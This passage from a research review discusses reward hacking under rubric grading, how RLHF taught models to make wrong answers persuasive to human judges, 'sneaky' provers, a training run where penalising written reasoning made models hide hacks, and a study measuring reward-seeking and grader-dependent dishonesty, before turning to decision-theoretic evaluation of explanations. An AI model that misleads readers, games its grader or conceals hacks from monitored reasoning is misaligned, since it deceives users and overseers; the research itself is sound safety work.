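A stronger grader is the most direct remedy for false credit, but it costs more. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model only for checks every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much as the model that graded training answers. A cheaper option is to ask the grader for evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini quote supporting text for each criterion about content, then checked that the quotation was in the answer. They used this only for evaluation, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

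Rubric dropout keeps the cheap grader but removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. All answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. If *u* is an answer's lead over its group in weighted points and *f* is the share of criteria dropped, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

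Here *δ<sub>k</sub>* is the answer's verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth a point each. If dropout removes half the criteria, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The noisier signal from the single-criterion lead might slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

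They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check its answers on two benchmarks that were not used in training:

| Stronger judge's score | Best during training, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, particularly in science. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can check for the peak.

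Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping half of all criteria at random removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and it improved results further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did slightly worse than ordinary training (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine). Yang and colleagues suspect that this puts extra pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

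A developer can also repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model tests its own rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, then revises the rubric to catch that flaw. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. The model must confirm each flaw in a separate step, and the cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

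The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all of those that adjusted for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since the study did not track whether the reward and a stronger judge's score diverged during training.

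Xia and colleagues keep the rubric but have answers compete separately on each dimension. They convert each answer's score on a dimension into standard deviations from the group's average, and then average the dimensions equally. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria on content and two on conciseness:

| Answer | Content criteria met | Conciseness criteria met | Ordinary reward | Separate competition |
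|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| C | 2 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.3 | −0.61 |

B wins when responses compete on each dimension separately, although the ordinary reward favours A. Late in training, this method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a model, from 67.4% to 72.5%. It raised the HealthBench score from 53.8 to 55.7, about the same as dropout. Averaging the dimensions equally without the conversion did worse than ordinary training (64.8% on Arena-Hard), because dimensions with widely spread scores then dominated the average.

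The researchers got a larger gain by adding a reward model trained on people's preferences, after subtracting the part of its score that the rubric already predicted. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose to 79.6%, compared with 77.1% for the preference model alone. Arena-Hard measures a judge's preferences, so it is a favourable test for this approach. The risks of preference models are covered in the next section.

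Small differences between these methods may be due to chance. The dropout study and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once, and Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did its main runs three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, ProRubric scored 3.5 and 5.6 points below the weighted sum in two runs and 6.6 points above it in the third. Xia and colleagues' gain of 9 points on the same benchmark is therefore less certain than it looks. The fall in appropriateness under a weighted sum is much less likely to be due to chance, since it was at least 25 points in all three runs.

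The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model did not solve the problem either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 under a weighted sum, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

In the same study, the most appropriate medical answers came from a model trained without reinforcement learning. It learned to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness score rose from 54.1 before training to 66.3, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The quality of the ready-made answers may account for much of this. However, the model's MedQA score fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, and a larger model trained by imitation lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. The gain in appropriateness still fits the pattern for selection, where choosing the best of a few answers can help even if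 optimizing much harder for the same score does harm.

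## Training explanations to satisfy their reader

Developers train models on rubrics, which list what an answer should contain, and also on a simpler signal, whether people approve of the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model predicts that approval, and its prediction is the reward for each answer. If the answer comes with an explanation, approval depends partly on how convincing the explanation is.

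### What a reader needs from an explanation

A reader who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by its explanation. This works only if explanations of right answers differ from explanations of wrong ones in some way the reader can notice. For example, a wrong proof often has a gap, and a teacher who spots it can reject the proof without knowing the answer.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and a reader accepts or rejects each one after reading its explanation. In this invented example, training raises approval from 60% to 80% without making any more answers right:

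| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Approval | 60% | 80% |
| Answers judged correctly | 70 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 67% | 53% |

The reader ends up judging answers hardly better than chance. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the reader's net benefit falls from 20 units to 4.

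This loss can't be detected from the approval rate alone. The reader was already accepting 80% of correct answers, so approval would also have risen to 80% if every answer had become correct and the explanations had worked as before.

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the reader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. Then:

$$\text{approval} = pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

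Before training, the gap between the reader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, *t* − *f*, is 0.4, so raising the share of right answers by 10 percentage points would raise approval by 4 points. If the reader accepted 10 points more of the wrong answers, approval would rise by 5. After training, *t* − *f* is only 0.08, and the same improvement in correctness would raise approval by less than one point. Training for approval therefore rewards correctness less as the reader gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

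Chen's limit on rules based on marked tokens also applies to readers who judge answers by their explanations alone. As the explanations of right and wrong answers become more alike, the best balanced accuracy such a reader can achieve approaches 0.5. Only differences that the reader notices count, so an expert with an hour to spare may still be able to judge explanations that a hurried reader can't.

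### People who judged answers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared people's judgments of 250 questions per task with the known correct answers.

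For the passages, 35 native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, too much for most people to read in that time, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

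The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose this rule because the students mostly relied on simple tests in a pilot study.

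| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. People who read arguments from the model trained on the specific reward picked the correct one of two answers less than half the time.

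The table suggests that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, though this is a rough estimate that assumes accuracy did not change. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and the number of mistaken judgments, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers mistakes. The increase in wrong outputs accepted is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and mistakes, which comes to 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 per 100 outputs. The change in right outputs accepted is half the difference, which comes to −4.8, 1.0 and about 0.

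Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either.

The most informative check was a version of the model trained on true correctness instead of predicted approval. Its accuracy improved, and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

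Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence was more persuasive, even when the model had made it up. Readers had been using the earlier flaws to recognise wrong answers, so removing them also removed useful information.

In the programming task, the reward was a good proxy for people's judgments. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's. A developer who validated the reward against people's judgments would have been satisfied with it, even though those judgments had a weaker correlation, 0.49, with true correctness.

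### How far the finding extends

The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The study also used strict time limits and didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. The passage results are more relevant here than the program results, because programs aren't explanations.

The later studies of rubric-trained models are consistent with the finding but don't replicate it, because none of them measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones before and after training.

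Training models to persuade can help readers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) on the same collection of passages. In that experiment, models trained only to persuade helped non-experts reach the right answer when two models debated opposite sides. Their arguments relied mainly on verified quotations. Readers of a debate also see the arguments for the right and wrong answers side by side, so they can tell them apart as long as the truth is easier to defend.

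Detecting misleading answers automatically may be harder than earlier tests suggested. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the model trained by ordinary RLHF.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

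Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that people could check them. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems with known answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct.

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions that solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before training. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

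This is consistent with what Wen and colleagues found when they trained on correctness. A reward for correctness doesn't encourage a model to make wrong answers convincing or right answers readable. How much readability suffers may depend on the task and the length of training.

The alternative, called checkability training, trains two models over several rounds. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then learns to write solutions in one of two assigned roles. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier also trains on the prover's latest solutions, including the incorrect ones that scored highly.

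The most effective reward starts from the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the group. Call the result *V′*. For the helpful role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is incorrect} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The table applies this to four invented solutions to one problem, with an average verifier score of 1:

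| Solution | Correct | Verifier's score | *V′* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| B | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | yes | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | no | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A reward for approval alone would favour A, and a reward for correctness alone would score B and C equally. Here only B earns a positive reward, and the convincing mistake gets the largest penalty.

Over successive rounds, the helpful role's solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them more accurately and quickly. By the end, contractors could check them as well as they could check solutions from before training, although the model solved many more problems. Making solutions checkable for the verifier also helped people, even though the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute in the main example.

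The training signal depended on knowing the right answers, which allowed the reward to penalise persuasive errors and each new verifier to learn what those errors looked like. The researchers also tried training provers for the verifier's approval alone, and counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. These attacks kept succeeding against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute.

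A stronger verifier helps training only up to a point. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

### What legibility costs

The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The reward may be one cause, because it discourages correct solutions that the verifier gives a low score, such as Solution C in the table.

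Some of the loss may instead come from the training method. One model played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it was learning to write wrong solutions at the same time. The researchers also suggest letting a model solve a problem in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof of correctness for the reader.

Readers benefit only when the prover is in its helpful role. Contractors became less accurate at judging solutions from the sneaky role as the rounds went on, although the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

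The method is also harder to apply where there is no record of the right answers, as with many medical or legal explanations. A legible solution helps a reader check whether the answer is right, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached that answer.

### When the reader is the developer

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Penalising suspicious reasoning can make these checks less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning.

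Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

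If hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the drop in mentions, although other differences between the two runs could have contributed. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

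### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

An explanation can also depend on what a model believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measures this dependence, which it calls reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

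Reward-seeking is a tendency, whereas reward hacking is a way of getting a high score, and either can occur without the other. A model can hack its reward by repeating a trick that worked in training, even if it has no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that graders reward good behaviour.

Simply telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe the claim. The researchers instead trained models further on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treated the claim as fact. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

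$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}(\text{grader rewards it, other authority opposes it}) - \mathrm{rate}(\text{grader opposes it, other authority prefers it})$$

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap. Teaching just one copy that graders like the style would not show that the model follows graders, because it might use the style more often merely from having read about it, or from inferring that users like it too.

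The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed less.

The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders reward. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

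To check the measure, the researchers used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. One was based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and could correctly identify which one each model favoured by using the measure on a set of short Python tasks.

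The gap shows that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but does not show why. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that the results fit both a model that seeks approval as its final goal and one that seeks approval as a means to some other goal.

In a discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, by Højmark and colleagues, a reply suggests that the paper's method could also measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The study did not explore this, and it did not test explanations. To apply the method to explanations, researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward expressing doubt and another that graders reward sounding certain. If the first copy expressed doubt much more often on the same questions, readers could not take a confident tone as evidence that an answer was right.

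## Measuring usefulness directly

Developers can measure usefulness without a quality score by testing whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to define what such a test should measure and how large a benefit is possible.

### Describing the task as a decision

The evaluator begins by specifying four things, illustrated here with a doctor's decision:

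- Actions: what the person can do. The doctor can order a biopsy or not.
- States: the facts that determine which action is best. The patient has the disease or doesn't.
- Utility function: a score for each combination of action and state. Guo and colleagues give 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and a fixed value *ε* between 0 and 1 for no biopsy.
- Prior: the probability of each state before anyone examines the case.

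A signal is anything the person learns before choosing, such as a scan, a model's prediction or an explanation. The evaluator then works out how well an ideal agent would do with and without it. This agent knows how often each signal occurs with each state, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its expected scores without a signal and with a signal *V* are:

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big]$$

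Here *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*. The difference, *R<sub>V</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, is the value of the signal.

Suppose *ε* is 0.5 and a certain pattern shows up on some patients' scans. These are invented figures for 100 patients:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the scan | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No pattern | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Without the scans, ordering a biopsy for every patient scores 0.40 on average and ordering none scores 0.50, so the ideal agent orders none. With the scans, it orders biopsies only for the 40 patients with the pattern, because 75% of them have the disease, compared with 17% of the other 60. This scores 30 + 60 × 0.5 = 60 points, or 0.60 per patient, so the value of the scans is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 per patient.

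### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (ICML 2026) defines three quantities. They measure how much anyone could gain from the information in a case, how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided, and how much better they decide once they see the explanation.

The theoretic value is *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, where *X* is all the information available about a case. In the example, it is 0.10. This is the most anyone could gain by using the information instead of ignoring it, and it is the same for every explanation of the task. If it is small compared with *R*<sub>∅</sub>, even an excellent explanation can help only a little.

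The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's own decisions don't already capture. Suppose doctors working without an explanation notice the pattern in only half of the patients who have it. They order 20 biopsies, 15 of which find the disease, and leave 80 patients alone, so they score (15 + 40)/100 = 0.55. An ideal agent who knew only the doctors' decisions could not do better than copy them. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

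The behavioural value is the causal effect of showing people the explanation. Suppose that in an experiment, doctors who see a heat map notice the pattern 80% of the time. They order 32 biopsies, 24 of which find the disease, and score (24 + 34)/100 = 0.58. The behavioural value is 0.03, which is three fifths of the score the doctors had been missing.

The behavioural value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value. If the doctors had been ordering biopsies for everyone, they would have scored 0.40, which is less than they would have scored by ordering none, even with no information about individual patients. Telling them only how common the disease is could then raise their score by 0.10. Guo and colleagues regard a result like this as a sign of a badly designed task.

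Their own medical estimate uses hospital records and chest X-rays from the MIMIC databases, with *ε* set to 0.5. The researchers generated the decisions attributed to doctors by applying a rule to radiology reports, and they used blood tests for heart problems to determine who had the disease. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation could in principle help a good deal. The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, which would mean that doctors capture almost none of the available information if their decisions matched the generated ones.

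When these values are estimated from real data, an agent that had memorised the outcome for each X-ray would seem to be always right, because no two X-rays are identical. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the agent's score on cases it has not seen. If doctors know things that are missing from the records, their decisions can improve the ideal agent's score, so the evaluator should include those decisions when calculating the ceiling.

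### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from most explanations

Many explanations are calculated from a case's inputs *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*. A heat map is one example, and a list of the most influential inputs is another. Proposition 1 of the paper states that such an explanation, *Z*, adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

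This is because *Z* is fixed once *X* and *Ŷ* are known, so seeing it cannot change the probability of any state. If the ideal agent has seen the scan, it has already taken the pattern into account and learns nothing new from a heat map that points to it. By the same argument, if the agent has all of the model's inputs, it learns nothing new from the prediction.

Any benefit from the explanation must therefore come from limits in how people use information. Guo and colleagues describe two such limits. People may extract only a blurred version of what the inputs contain, as when a doctor overlooks a faint pattern. Or they may have the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation can then help them judge whether to trust the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no basis for that judgment, and can benefit only if the explanation directly conveys something about the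 state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

This limits what a faithfulness score can show. An ideal agent that has the inputs gains nothing from a heat map, whether it is perfectly faithful or random. A faithful heat map may help real readers, but only if it corrects an error they make. A developer who reports high faithfulness as evidence of usefulness needs to identify that error and test whether the explanation corrects it.

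Proposition 1 does not apply if the reader lacks some of the inputs. A bank clerk who can't see an applicant's payment history could learn about it from an explanation. The argument also assumes the model is known. When an auditor wants to find out what a model has learned, a faithful description of its internal activity can provide information that the inputs and outputs don't.

### What the framework found in earlier experiments

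Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. All three kinds of explanation did raise accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
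|---|---|---|
| Heat map of influential words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heat map of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People did better with the random heat map, even though it contained no information about the model's reasons. The intervals for the random and real heat maps overlap, so the real one may have added little beyond the effect of highlighting some words.

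In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. Almost none of the explanations contained information that people's own decisions didn't already capture, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after they knew the results, so it is weaker evidence than a real prediction.

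A third demonstration tested whether descriptions of two small models' internal features helped an auditor tell the models apart. One model had been trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. The theoretic value stopped growing after the three most important features, when the descriptions alone contained nearly all of the available information. But the auditor's accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five, so the auditor was using little of what the descriptions offered. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result does not show what a human auditor would gain.

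### How to design the experiment

To measure the behavioural value, researchers need to assign people or cases to conditions at random, because if people choose whether to read explanations, the most motivated may be the ones who do. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), which covered more than 2,000 completed lessons, learners who opted for feedback from a language model consistently did better than those who declined it. After the researchers adjusted for who opted in, only a small effect remained.

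The choice of conditions determines what the experiment can show. Each row of this table adds something to the row above:

| What participants see | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The case alone | (starting point) |
| The case and the AI's recommendation | The effect of the advice |
| The same, with an empty or random explanation | The effect of having any explanation |
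| The same, with the real explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

An experiment that compares only the first and last rows counts any effect of the advice as an effect of the explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by contrast, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions both with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the predictions and 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The study had no empty explanation for comparison, so some of the gain could come from the extra attention that any explanation encourages.

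*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* used a similar comparison for diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Clinicians first diagnosed without help. Then one group saw only the AI's predictions, while the other also saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants thought the support was useful, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

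The cases need to include some where the AI is wrong, and the researcher should report the results for those separately. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They gain eight correct answers and lose two. Accuracy rises by six points, although the explanation has not helped anyone tell good advice from bad. Telling people to trust the AI more might have worked as well. The same explanation would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than half the time.

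Accuracy and reliance on wrong advice are two of the main outcomes to measure. Time is another, because an explanation that doubles the time per case may not be worth a small gain in accuracy. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) adds a fourth outcome, how people gather information themselves. In its mathematical model, AI advice can make final decisions worse by leading people to skip a valuable follow-up test or records check.

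The sample has to be large enough to detect realistic effects. A researcher needs about 1,500 independent decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. The number is higher when each person makes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

### When the explanation is meant to teach

An explanation meant to teach should be judged by how well people later perform without help. Their accuracy while using the AI can be a poor guide to this, as an experiment on recommending exercise shows. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Participants did five cases alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone. The AI made wrong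 but plausible suggestions in four of the 14.

Some participants saw one-sided explanations, which gave the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw contrastive ones, which compared that choice with the mistake people were most likely to make. For example, many people choose resistance training for a retired woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, so the contrastive explanation gives the reasons why pilates, the AI's choice, is better for flexibility.

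| | Correct with AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | not applicable | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrastive explanations than from the other kind (p = 0.02), but the two kinds did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often people followed wrong advice. A researcher who had measured only accuracy during the task, or only asked participants about their experience, would have missed the difference in learning. How much participants learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (a correlation of −0.09).

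The experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much the one-sided explanations contributed. It does show that the content of an explanation can affect learning. The final test came immediately, so the experiment also can't show how long the benefit lasts.

Most recent trials of learning compare access to an AI with no access, which mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of having the AI do the work. Their results conflict:

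- In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.
- In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on an unaided exam by 17%.
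- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those who had had the assistant did worse once it was gone, and gave up more readily.
- In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, students trained with AI were no more accurate without it than students trained conventionally.

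One likely reason for the conflict is that people use the AI differently. Contractor and Reyes found that students most often asked it to explain concepts. Those who had it write for them initially submitted better essays, but had no such advantage a week later. They were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, and had chosen to use it that way. A randomised result in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. AI access alone had no significant effect on unaided test scores, but feedback that prompted people to reflect on their learning led them to hand fewer problems to the AI and score higher.

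The test can also mislead. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed data from 289 medical students who later diagnosed 30 cases without help. The right answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student who had only become more likely to say "positive" would seem to have learned. A test can be too easy to show a difference. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students answered about 88% of multiple-choice questions correctly whether their explanations were varied or generic, but open-ended questions did show an advantage for varied explanations.

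### Trials that also scored the teaching

Few trials have both scored the teaching material and measured learning. The largest is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,383 people took half of a practice GRE, an American graduate admissions test. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did. The average gain from AI tutoring was within 0.6 points of that from human tutoring, which met the researchers' standard for equivalence.

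Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI tutors, using eight questions on qualities such as relevance, difficulty and accuracy. The models differed clearly in the experts' preferences, but not in learning gains. Average gains for the 12 main AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and most had a margin of error of more than two points either way. Some models that experts ranked low still matched human tutors.

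This is a reason not to choose a tutor by its lesson plans, but it does not show that the experts' scores were worthless. The gains were too similar across tutors for the study to detect a moderate relationship between scores and gains. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that speed made up for weaker materials, since tutors that replied faster had more active students. In addition, the experts judged lesson plans, but most of the explaining took place in conversation. No group practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain over the videos may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

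Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, scored an AI tutor's feedback on 10,235 pieces of students' code and recorded what the students did next. A revised version of the tutor scored only slightly higher on most of the rubric. For example, it located the student's mistake correctly 95.8% of the time, up from 90.0%. But the share of its feedback sentences that students acted on was 9 to 21 percentage points higher, depending on the assignment. Different students used the two versions, in different years, and they were not tested without the tutor's help. Acting on feedback is closer to learning than a rubric score is, but a student can copy a correction without understanding it.

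### Objections and replies

One objection is that people disagree about utility functions. In the biopsy example, a missed disease scores the same as a healthy patient left alone, which many doctors would reject. The choice of *ε* also matters a great deal:

| Value of no biopsy (*ε*) | Best score without the scan | Best score with the scan | Theoretic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
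| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

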